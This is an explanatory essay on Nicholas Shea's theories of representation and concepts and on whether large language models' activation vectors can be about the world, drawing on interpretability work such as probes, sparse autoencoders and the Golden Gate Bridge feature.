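# Nicholas Shea on whether large language models have representations and concepts

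## What does Shea think makes an inner state a representation?

Nicholas Shea is a British philosopher of mind, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. He trained in mathematics and practised as an intellectual property barrister, according to the University of Oxford's *Nicholas Shea*. He is now Professor of Philosophy at the Institute of Philosophy, University of London, and became a Fellow of the British Academy in 2026, according to the Academy's *Professor Nicholas Shea FBA*. He set out a theory of representation in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which won the Lakatos Award for philosophy of science (LSE, *Nicholas Shea wins the 2020 Lakatos Award*, 2020), and a theory of concepts in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024).

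A thermometer reading, a sentence and a thought about dinner are all about something, and all of them can be wrong. Philosophers call such things representations. A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical state that carries that content. Sentences and thermometer readings have content because people take them to mean something. This doesn't explain how states inside a head get their content, because nobody inside the head interprets them. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what gives these inner states their content.

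The same question comes up for large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these lists. The list at any given layer is called an activation vector, and it can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. At the end, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge amount of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then usually train it further on feedback, such as rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Activation vectors are the obvious candidates for vehicles, and other philosophers have applied Shea's theory to them,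 but Shea developed the theory with brains in mind.

Shea designed his theory of content for the unconscious processing that lets a person reach for a cup or keep to a path, and it sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experience. It starts from a pattern of explanation that Shea finds throughout cognitive science, in which correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. A theory of content therefore has to define success and explain how inner states contribute to it. Shea calls his theory varitel semantics because a variety of functions and relations can give rise to content.

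### Task functions

For Shea, a system succeeds when it performs a task function. A task function must be robust, meaning that the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant external conditions. For example, a squirrel robustly reaches a bird feeder if it gets there despite the wind, a near fall and a "squirrel-proof" collar. A ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater does not produce its outcome robustly, because it does the same thing whatever its circumstances.

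Something must also have stabilised the outcome, which means that the system produces it now partly because of what outcomes of that type did in the past. Shea lists natural selection, learning from feedback and, for organisms only, contribution to the individual's own survival as stabilising processes. For example, people who put on prism goggles that shift their view 15 degrees to the left miss a target at first, then adjust over a series of trials until they hit it again, and feedback stabilises that outcome. The reward need not have any biological value and can be money or a parent's smile. Someone who picks up a habit just by watching others has not learned it from feedback, although cultural transmission, as a form of selection, may have stabilised the habit.

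Under Shea's definition, a robust outcome is a task function if one of these processes has stabilised it or if somebody intentionally designed the system to produce it. Shea's example of the second case is a robot designed to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. No feedback would stabilise that outcome, but it is still the robot's task function. Shea mostly sets design aside because, as Rupert (2021) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, a designer's intentions already have content, so they cannot show how content arises in the first place.

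### Relations a system can exploit

The other half of the theory concerns how inner states relate to the world. One such relation is correlational information. An item *a* being in state F carries correlational information about *b* being in state G whenever

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb),

that is, whenever the state of *a* changes the probability of the state of *b*. This is very weak. To be exploitable, the correlation must also hold throughout some region for a single underlying reason, so that it is no accident when it extends to new cases. Someone who has only ever counted rings in young trees can rightly expect a tree with forty-two rings to be forty-two years old, because the same process lays down the rings in both.

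Structural correspondence is a match between relations. Take a relation V among vehicles, a relation H among things in the world, and a mapping *f* from the vehicles to the things. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a road map, V might be the relation "within 5 cm of" between points on the map, and H the relation "within 5 km of" between the places they stand for. But such correspondences are far too easy to find for correspondence alone to make something a representation. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade corresponded, under some mapping, to the mountains and rivers of India, yet nobody could have used them to navigate. He therefore also requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to V, and that H matter to the system's task functions.

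Even with these restrictions, an inner state will correlate with many things that have nothing to do with its content. On Shea's account, the correlations that fix content play an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm that runs over its inner states. A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation works only with the help of some further correlation. A component that carries unmediated information about a condition represents that condition. The same test applies to structural correspondences. Shea treats meeting these requirements as sufficient for content but allows that content may arise in other ways.

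### A device on a track

Shea's own illustration is a toy device that moves along a line to a power source. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the track is 100 cm long and the power source is at 70 cm. A register *r* tracks the device's position. Another register, *t*, varies at random until the device happens to hit the power source and recharge, and then locks at 70. The device computes δ = t − r and sets its velocity to a tenth of δ per second. At 20 cm, δ is 50 and the device moves right at 5 cm per second. At 60 cm it has slowed to 1 cm per second, and at 70 cm it stops. If someone pushes it off course, it comes back. The device reaches the power source robustly, and a simple kind of learning has stabilised this outcome, so reaching the power source is a task function.

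If the device is equally likely to be in any 10 cm stretch of track, the probability that it is between 20 and 30 cm is 0.1. When *r* reads between 20 and 30, that probability might rise to 0.95. This correlation, together with those between *t* and the location of the power source and between δ and the distance remaining, explains how the device reaches the power source. So *r* represents the device's position. If a lamp at one end makes the track brighter there, *r* also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain the device's arrival only if we add that it varies with position. Because its role is mediated in this way, *r* does not represent brightness.

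If noise adds 10 to *r*, the device stops at 60 cm, where *r* is 70 and δ is zero. It fails to recharge because *r* misrepresents the device's position.

### The rat's map

Shea illustrates structural correspondence with place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. Individually, these cells only correlate with places, and their arrangement in the brain does not match the layout of the surroundings. But cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and when the rat is resting or about to set off, they fire in sequences that match routes through the space, including the route it is about to take to food. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat's brain runs through several such sequences and picks the shortest.

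If so, the brain is using co-activation between cells as a proxy for closeness between places, and closeness matters to an animal looking for an efficient route to food. The co-activation of two cells then represents that two places are near each other. The representation can also be wrong. For example, if a stray association linked the cells for two places at opposite ends of a maze, the rat would mistake a long route for a short one, and the false link would explain the detour.

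Much depends here on how the brain uses the cells. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out that the brain might instead keep a list of pairs of places the rat has moved between. In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply* (2022), Shea agreed that much of the evidence fits this alternative, and that if it were true, co-activation would not represent closeness.

### How specific is the content?

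Philosophers have long tested theories of content on the frog, which shoots its tongue at flies but also at small dark pellets. They ask whether the nerve cell that triggers the strike represents a fly, a small dark thing, or a pattern of light on the retina.

Shea's theory rules out several candidates for what the cell that triggers a frog's tongue strike represents. One is "something small and dark". Natural selection stabilised the strike because it caught food, and the prey's nutrition keeps the frog alive, not its size or colour. The theory also rules out the pattern of light, which explains the catch only given that such patterns go with flies. "There is a fly somewhere nearby" is too coarse, because different cells send the tongue to different places, and an explanation that gives each cell its own location does better. The cell can represent a fly even though the frog can't tell flies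 from pellets, and it is in error when a pellet sets it off.

Shea declines to choose between the two remaining candidates, "fly" and "flying nutritious object", because nothing in so simple a mechanism could support the distinction. Systems with more interacting parts should have more specific contents, since the content of each part has to make sense alongside the contents of the others.

### Swampman

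Since stabilisation happens over time, this theory makes content depend on history. The standard objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. The duplicate, called Swampman, would behave just like the original, and the question is whether its inner states would be about anything.

For the simple systems his theory covers, Shea accepts that a swamp duplicate, a copy assembled by chance, has no contents when it first appears, because there is nothing yet for content to explain. Suppose such a machine reliably catches passing objects until a random change makes it reliably let them glance off the edge of its hand. Without a history, there is no answer to whether it is now failing or succeeding at something new. There is an answer once the machine has caught a few objects and feedback has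 tuned its behaviour. Older theories that base content on evolution alone would deny the machine content even after a lifetime of learning, which is much harder to accept. Shea also leaves open whether a swamp human's conscious thoughts would have content from the start. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) conclude that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not rule out its having representations.

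### Objections from Egan and Krakauer

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea gets specific contents only by tacitly relying on theorists' preferences. The frog's cell correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. These correlations are all objective, and in Egan's view the frog exploits them equally. Explanations that mention nutrition are simpler and more transparent to us, but a theory that aims to find content in nature cannot rely on that fact about us.

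Shea replied in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* that "unmediated" refers to causes, not to tidy explanations. Suppose a rat finds food after setting off from a spot that happens to have a black dot on the floor. The rat got its food because of where it started, not because of the dot, and this is true whoever is doing the explaining. This seems right about dots, and about the colour of flies. The causal facts do not decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", but Shea does not claim a specific content in that case, so Egan's complaint has less force there.

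Egan's other objection is harder to answer. Egan argues that even if Shea is right about the cluster of robust outcomes, stabilisation and exploited correlations, the cluster already explains the behaviour, and saying that a state "represents" something is just a convenient gloss. Shea replies that correlations alone do not show which outcomes count as successes, and that content consists in the further causal facts that do. But Egan can accept those facts too and still ask what the word "content" adds. In the book, Shea treats this as a dispute about a label, which Egan denies. Egan has since restated the position in a *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, and Heemskerk has defended the explanatory role of content against it in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*. The two sides differ very little on which inner states track what and how a system uses them.

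The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks that, on Shea's theory, too many systems have representations. As Shea reports the objection, a real representation requires something like a model that the system can run separately from its current input, as in planning a route before moving. Simpler systems pass signals from input to behaviour, and we can explain what they do without mentioning representations. Shea replies that this confuses how we tell that a system has representations with what it is to have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's flight, yet the structures it describes are present in both cases. Shea concedes that representation has little explanatory benefit in some simple systems, which is slightly awkward because the case for his theory began with what content explains.

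The theory excludes some capable systems. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body, and seems to do so robustly. If direct reflexes produce the wiping, and the frog exploits no inner states for their relation to the world, then on Shea's account the wiping involves no representation. Another animal might make the same movements by using representations, so one would have to examine the inner workings to tell the two cases apart.

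## Can a model trained on text have states that are about the world?

Researchers can read and alter every number inside a language model, so they can examine its workings far more closely than a frog's. Shea does not appear to have published an application of varitel semantics to language models. An undated abstract posted by the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science gives Shea's view that such accounts of representation are "equally applicable" to deep neural networks, which include language models. In an author's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea described research into the workings of trained networks as "in its infancy" and left open what the networks represent. The applications below are by other philosophers who use or adapt varitel semantics.

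The usual reason for doubt comes from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to see how its signal for "coconut" could be about coconuts. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

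Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's activation vectors can be about anything outside language, regardless of how human readers interpret them. They distinguish the link between a representation and a thing in the world from other links that people call grounding, such as those between words and sensory images. Linking a word to an image does not solve the problem, because the image needs a link to the world too. They draw two requirements from Shea and from philosophers with similar theories. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both requirements without senses or a body, but they do not claim that such models understand anything. Goldstein and Levinstein,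 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation.

### What is the model's task?

On Shea's theory, we can't say when a state misrepresents until we know what the system is supposed to achieve. A language model's task might be to predict text, to satisfy human raters, or to be right about the world.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which the same answer succeeds at one task and fails at another. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write or to satisfy raters who missed the news, but fails if its task is to state the facts.

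Williams uses Shea's idea of stabilisation to choose between these tasks. In pre-training, the first stage of training, each adjustment depends only on which token came next. Training favours a false continuation if it is the likely one, so the task is prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores are used to train the language model. Because developers ask the raters to favour honest and helpful answers, this training selects answers partly for what they mean. Williams concludes that models trained this way can have the task of giving appropriate and true answers.

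That conclusion may be too quick, because raters reward what they believe, and if they are wrong, feedback stabilises the wrong answer. The model may have learned to please raters, as a child rewarded only by a parent's smiles may have learned to please the parent. The case that the model has a task beyond winning approval looks stronger when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works. But these checks mostly cover code and mathematics, so they don't help much to show that a model has states about coconuts.

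*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, questions whether training a model is genuine learning, or the kind of learning that can give states functions. Shea's definition of stabilisation seems less demanding, and training seems to meet it, because each training step depends on how far the model's output was from the target, much as people in prism goggles adjust after each miss.

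If content is historical, it depends on how a model was trained as well as on how it now runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that goes through pre-training only and, by chance, ends up with the same settings as a second model that also received human feedback. The two would give identical answers, but any state that owes its content to feedback in the second model would lack that content in the first. Nobody could therefore determine a model's contents from its settings alone.

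### From text to the world

Language models have no direct contact with most of what people write about, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the world has shaped the text they are trained on. People describe events roughly in the order they happened, and words for related things tend to occur together. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. On this view, a language model is likewise connected to the world through other people's testimony.

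Williams is more cautious, because people often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This seems a bigger problem for passing events than for lasting facts. What people write about the location of Paris depends quite reliably on where Paris is.

The function requirement is harder to meet than the requirement to carry information, and Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two main ways a model could meet it. One is through human feedback. If developers reward factual accuracy, inner states that help produce true answers survive training because of the information they carry. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, and a model can have them even if it sometimes makes things up. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that feedback is a fairly marginal adjustment to a model that is already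 impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system need not be impressive to have states with content, since quite simple animals have them. Feedback adds a standard of correctness that depends on the world. This answers Grindrod, but it assumes that feedback rewards truth and not just agreement with the raters.

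The other route needs only pre-training, and they put it forward more tentatively. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model that works out the situation behind a text can predict many different descriptions without memorising them all. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found directions in its activation space corresponding to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

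This is good evidence that the model uses something that works like a board. It is weaker evidence that a model trained on text can have states about the physical world. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the position, so one could also describe the same inner state as a summary of the moves so far. No amount of text fully determines the state of a bridge, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the pre-training route to work only in limited domains.

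They also suggest that examples in a prompt can set a temporary task about the world, such as matching colour names to colour codes, which selects suitable activations without changing the model's settings. This is less clearly stabilisation in Shea's sense, since the model's earlier answers need not have had any consequences.

### Williams's two conditions

Structural correspondence might seem to avoid the octopus problem, since a map can match a place without touching it. Researchers have found many such matches. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations for prompts naming historical events lie in roughly chronological order along certain directions. Williams argues that a match like this is not enough, because the model may be using the statistics of words, which happen to mirror the world. Williams sets two conditions, drawing heavily on Shea's account of when a system exploits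 a correspondence:

- *Causal sensitivity*: later processing must respond to the relation among the inner states.
- *Success relevance*: how well the system performs its task must depend on how closely that relation matches the relation in the world.

For causal sensitivity, Williams uses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on capital cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns France the point (2, 5) and Paris the point (6, 6). The step from country to capital is (4, 1). If Poland is at (3, 2), the same step leads to (7, 3), which should be near Warsaw. Merullo and colleagues took the vector a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. "China" then moved towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams also supposes that the model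 works out the step by comparing France with Paris, but calls this somewhat speculative.

Success relevance is harder to show. The model might be tracking which city is the capital of which country, or just which city names tend to occur with which country names. These sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting the model's activations to fit the facts more closely, then separately adjusting them to fit the word patterns, and seeing which improves performance more. Performance has to be measured on the model's own task, which is producing probable text for a model with pre-training only and giving true answers for a model trained to give them.

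Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models and pushed the activations for cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at identifying a city's country. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have scored them on predicting text and not on geography. They also did not test the rival match with word patterns. Williams concludes that text-trained models could represent the world through structural correspondence, but that further experiments must show whether they do.

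Shea's requirement that a relation play an unmediated role makes the choice of task matter even more, although Williams does not put it this way. A state might correlate both with Poland's capital and with what people write about Poland's capital. If the task is to predict text, the writing explains success directly, and the facts explain it only because people mostly write the truth. The facts then have the same role as brightness in Shea's device on a track, and the state represents the writing. If the task is to be right, the facts explain success directly and the state represents them instead.

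Some states within a longer computation may be exceptions. Williams imagines a model predicting the words of somebody who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capital of Poland and then work out what mistake the speaker would make. The initial state could be about Poland even though the overall task is to predict text.

### Representations of representations

The remaining worry, raised in the conference abstract *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, is that texts and photographs are themselves human representations. If training selects inner states only for matching what people say and believe, and never for matching the things themselves, then those states represent only human representations. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defends the related view that language models are models of the text they were trained on. Klein's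 argument is based on the premise that they compute in simpler formats than those behind human language. But a simple format can still carry content about the world, and Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report that Klein accepts that language models can represent causal structures in the world.

The uranium example shows that indirect contact can be enough for content, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about selection. Someone who learns about uranium from books belongs to a community where some people mine and measure it, and can correct mistakes about it. A text-trained model benefits from those corrections only once they reach its training text or its raters.

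Adding a camera or a robot does not automatically give a model states that are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, and argue that matching is its only clear standard of success. In SayCan, a language model gave instructions to a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. In a later *Brains Blog* summary of their argument, they contrast such cases with newer robotics models whose training connects perception and action to results in the physical world. Training preserves some of these models' states partly because they help bring about the right result, and the worry about human representations is much weaker here.

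### How to find a linear feature

All of these arguments have to be applied to some inner state of the model. Researchers often look for linear features, which are directions in activation space that track some property. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the idea that models represent high-level concepts linearly "widely believed folk wisdom" and noted that people meant at least three different things by it.

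A linear probe finds a direction for a property chosen in advance. Researchers collect activation vectors **x** from, say, sentences that mention a bridge and sentences that don't. They then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score **w**·**x** + *b* is high for the bridge sentences and low for the others. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a large stock of directions:

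**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

Here each **d** is a feature's direction and each f measures how active that feature is. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and large totals of f, so most f values are zero for any given token. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

Both methods find correlations, but a model may contain information it never uses. Shea compares this to neurons that differ slightly in colour. The colours might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Researchers can test for use by adding some amount of a direction to **x**, or removing it, and seeing whether the output changes as expected. If it does, later processing is sensitive to that direction, which meets only the first of Williams's conditions. A very large change can also push the model into a state it would never normally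 be in, so small changes that improve or damage ordinary performance are better evidence.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or included a picture of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept bringing up the bridge and described itself as the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from images as well as text, so it had more information to learn from than the octopus.

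The feature might represent the bridge itself, text about the bridge, or the words likely to come next. The model's constant talk about the bridge doesn't show which, because we would expect it in all three cases.

If the feature represented upcoming words, it should raise the probability of much the same words whenever it was active, and be inactive when the bridge was relevant but those words were unlikely. The feature responds to pictures and to different languages, which counts against the idea that it represents upcoming words. *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs* (Bau, 2026) likewise describes a progression from tokens to representations that do not depend on any one language. But a feature that responds to many kinds of input could still have the function of helping to predict output, so researchers would also need to check how later layers use it.

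To tell whether the feature represents the bridge or text about it, researchers would need cases where the two differ. Suppose many writers get the bridge's length wrong. Researchers could adjust the states that link the feature to a length, first towards the true figure and then towards the popular one. If the true figure did more to improve performance on a task that training had stabilised, that would be evidence that the feature represents the bridge, while the opposite result would be evidence that it represents the text. Mistakes would also be informative, because Shea's theory starts from the way false representations explain failures. For example, if a description of a similar red bridge in Lisbon activated the feature and the model then gave directions to San Francisco, a false representation of which bridge was in question would explain the failure.

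Anthropic did not design its experiments to make these comparisons. The feature responds to many languages and to pictures, which makes upcoming words the least plausible of the three candidates, but it could still represent either the bridge or text about the bridge. Its content may also be partly indeterminate. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in what the frog's state represents, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training history may give it "alien" contents that do not match human concepts.

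### Structures that no single direction captures

Some information in language models does not lie along one direction. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found the days of the week arranged in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day *k* sits at roughly

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

A probe that measures only the horizontal direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both have a value of about 0.62. Moving an activation around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

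In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that we should not expect a single kind of vehicle or format. Some content may be carried by directions and some by distances between activations, and what a model stores in its settings is different from what passes through it as activations. Like Shea, Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. Distances meet this condition because attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare activations at different positions in the text, use them.

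Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a detailed example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model encodes the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Each feature covers a stretch of the curve, and the researchers compare these features to place cells. Attention heads rotate the curve, which lets the model compare the count with the line width. Intervening on these states changed the model's predictions about line breaks. This comes close to meeting both of Williams's conditions, but the curve represents a property of the text, the length of a line.

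## Do language models have concepts in Shea's sense?

A model could have states that are about the world and still have no concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for line length helps it place line breaks, but the experiments gave no evidence that the model can use the curve for anything else. A person with a concept of length can think about the length of a line, a queue or a bridge, and wonder whether it is too long. Shea's theory of concepts is meant to explain this ability, not what gives a concept its content, so we can't tell from varitel semantics alone whether language models have concepts.

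### Content-specific computation

Part of the theory comes from *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2023, published online in 2021), which distinguishes two kinds of step from one representation to another. A content-specific step is reliable only because of what those particular representations are about. For example, someone who thinks that Fido is a dog may go straight to the thought that Fido barks. This works because dogs usually bark, and it doesn't help with inferences about parrots. A non-content-specific step works in the same way whatever the representations are about. If all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, then Abe flies, and the step would be the same if we replaced sparrows and flying with meerkats and skittishness.

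Shea thinks a basic neural network relies mostly on content-specific steps. If a network is trained to label photographs, the correct use of the label "train" has almost no bearing on the correct use of "cherry", so training has to build in a large collection of separate responses. Although the network performs the same kind of arithmetic on every photograph, Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activation that represent things, not to the arithmetic that produces them.

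Learned responses of this kind are fast, but they take a lot of training and work badly when the relevant history is long. Shea takes this point from Charles Gallistel, a long-standing critic of neural networks. Suppose an animal sees nearly ripe fruit on a tree, and the sighting should affect which way it turns days later. If the animal has only learned responses, it needs one for every sequence of observations that might matter. With ten possible observations at each of six moments, there are already a million sequences. It would be much easier to store a memory of the fruit and use it when it becomes relevant.

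Deep episodic reinforcement learning networks work this way. One that learns to play a video game stores each screen it encounters, what it did next and how much reward followed. When a new screen comes up, it estimates the value of each action from what happened on similar screens, and gives closer matches more weight:

value = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Each s is a stored screen's similarity to the new one, and each r is the reward that followed the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jumping earned 10 on a screen with similarity 0.8 and 4 on a screen with similarity 0.2. The value of jumping is then 8.8. If ducking has a value of 3, the network jumps.

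This calculation is non-content-specific, because it is the same whatever the screens show. But it works well only if similar situations have similar representations, which a deep network learns to produce, largely through content-specific steps. The combined system can learn from a single experience, but each decision takes more computation as the system stores more memories.

Shea argues that human-like thought needs both kinds of computation. Learned responses make good use of long experience but help little in a situation unlike any before. General reasoning can deal with new situations, but it is slow and could be applied to far too many things. Human concepts are used in both. Seeing certain shapes and colours leads more or less automatically to the thought "that's a cat", and the same concept of a cat can then be used in a logical argument.

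Shea put language models partly on each side of this line. He described GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt as a learned response to one very long input. But he also cited evidence that some parts of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do fairly general jobs, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

### Concepts as plug-and-play devices

*Concepts at the Interface* (Shea 2024) gives a fuller account of how people combine the two. Concepts are the freely recombinable elements of deliberate thought. Someone who can think that Layla loves Rishi can also think that Rishi loves Layla, and can put either of them into thoughts about almost anything else. Shea opens the book by asking readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown, a combination few of them will have thought of before.

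For Shea, a concept is a label in working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at a given moment. The label gives access to much more information in long-term memory. Brain damage can affect the information and its use separately. People with semantic dementia lose knowledge, such as what a cup is for, while people with semantic aphasia keep much of their knowledge but have trouble using it.

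In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher illustrates the theory with lavender. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, we can infer that some plants are purple, without knowing anything else about lavender. But someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door might picture it there, imagine the sound of the bees and recall that it grows well in south-facing places. The same concept takes part in the logical inference and sets off simulations in special-purpose systems, such as those for vision and hearing. Shea therefore calls concepts plug-and-play devices, with a plug at each end.

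Simulation can produce answers that reasoning does not. Shea describes an experiment in which people predicted when water would spill from glasses of various shapes as they tipped. Those who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Their systems for movement and vision had learned something from years of handling glasses that the people themselves could not put into words.

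The results of different simulations also have to be combined. Shea calls the place where they are combined the global playground, a term he takes from the neuroscientist Claire Sergent. Suppose I am in a shop, wondering whether a chair will fit in my car. I imagine rotating it and see that it will fit with the back seat down, but then I realise there would be no room for the children. I notice the problem because the chair, the seat and the children are all part of one imagined situation. Storing the facts side by side would not be enough. When each eye sees a different picture, for example, some areas of the brain process both pictures, but others represent a single coherent scene.

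### Finding what is relevant

Shea uses this account to address the frame problem, which is how a thinker finds relevant information when it can't check everything it knows. This is difficult because almost anything could be relevant. For example, deforestation in Borneo is relevant to choosing breakfast if the margarine contains palm oil.

A basic neural network mostly avoids the problem, because training has already built in what tends to matter. This approach eventually fails for the reason Gallistel gave, and a system that stores memories instead has to search them. Shea suggests that people do much of this searching with their special-purpose systems. These systems often represent similar things as close together, and the context determines which kind of similarity counts. A tiger and a dolphin are close in size but far apart in danger, so thinking about danger should bring different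 animals to mind than thinking about size. Shea claims only that this is a partial solution.

In a review of Shea's book, also titled *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) objects that similarity is not the same as relevance. Choosing the right kind of similarity for the occasion seems to require knowing what is relevant, which was the original problem. Shea argues in the book that the concepts in a thought narrow one another down, as "leaf" limits "green" to the colours of foliage. This works for leaves, but it is less clear how it explains connections between distant topics, such as breakfast and Borneo.

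Machery also asks what it takes for a concept to be connected to a particular body of information. Thinking about cats can bring up images of cats, but it can also make someone think about poetry. If the poetry counts, a concept connects to more or less everything, and calling it a label for anything in particular is misleading. If it doesn't count, Shea needs to say why. The same difficulty arises in applying the theory to language models, because almost any word of the prompt can influence what the model does with any other. Without a clearer test of connection, it is hard to say what a model's concept of lavender would have to connect to.

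### Shea's exchange with Fisher

Fisher raised the question of language models in November 2025, in a symposium on the book at the *Brains Blog*. ChatGPT gives sensible advice about planting lavender by a front door. Fisher argues that it does so without a concept of lavender, for two reasons:

- Language models have no senses and no body. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so.
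- They do not seem to have anything like a long-term memory for facts about lavender. They work out a probable continuation afresh each time, and it happens to express facts because human writing does.

Fisher concludes that the models fail the plug-and-play test, but leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

Shea agrees that language models lack many of the systems in which people run simulations, and so cannot do the same kind of concept-driven simulation. But he does not conclude that they lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in more or less demanding ways. A demanding definition could require varied stores of information, working memory, a global playground and control over one's own attention. An undemanding one could require only the ability to combine representations in a general-purpose way, and would cover young children, computational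 systems and perhaps some other animals. Shea declines to pick one, and says the important thing is to be clear about which abilities we mean and what they explain. He therefore gives no yes-or-no answer to whether language models have concepts.

Shea asserts that people differ deeply from the chatbots of the time, because people combine general reasoning with simulation in special-purpose systems and the chatbots did not. This claim does not depend on how we define "concept".

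Shea leaves open whether a model trained only on text could have a special-purpose system for something sensory. Citing work by Anders Søgaard, he considers a language model that has learned how similar the various colours are to one another. Text might be enough to place orange between red and yellow, for example. Shea suggests that the model might then have a colour space in which it could run simulations, and so a capacity for sensory representation without eyes. Whether it has this capacity would presumably depend on how it uses the space. There would be some evidence of simulation if the model could work out which of two newly described paints looks more like a third by using distances that no text had stated, rather than by repeating what people say about colours.

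### How Fisher's argument applies to systems of late 2026

The premise about senses is now only partly true. The leading models take images as well as text, and some take sound and video. They still can't smell, and most have no body. Shea allowed in his reply that a model connected to a robot might count as using sensorimotor knowledge.

However, plug-and-play requires more than an extra input. A person can picture lavender when none is in sight, and a model that only processes the pictures people give it has not shown that it can do this. A system that generates an image and then examines it comes closer. So does one that writes and runs a short program to check whether a chair will fit in a car, since the program does the intermediate work and the model gets the result. But such a program contains only the measurements and rules the model puts into it, whereas a person's sense of how chairs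 turn comes from years of moving things around.

The premise about stored knowledge was doubtful even in 2025. On Shea's own account, a trained network stores what it has learned, though it spreads this information across all its weights rather than keeping separate memories. The experiments on capital cities suggest that models can draw on such information systematically. Many systems now also keep notes between conversations and look them up later.

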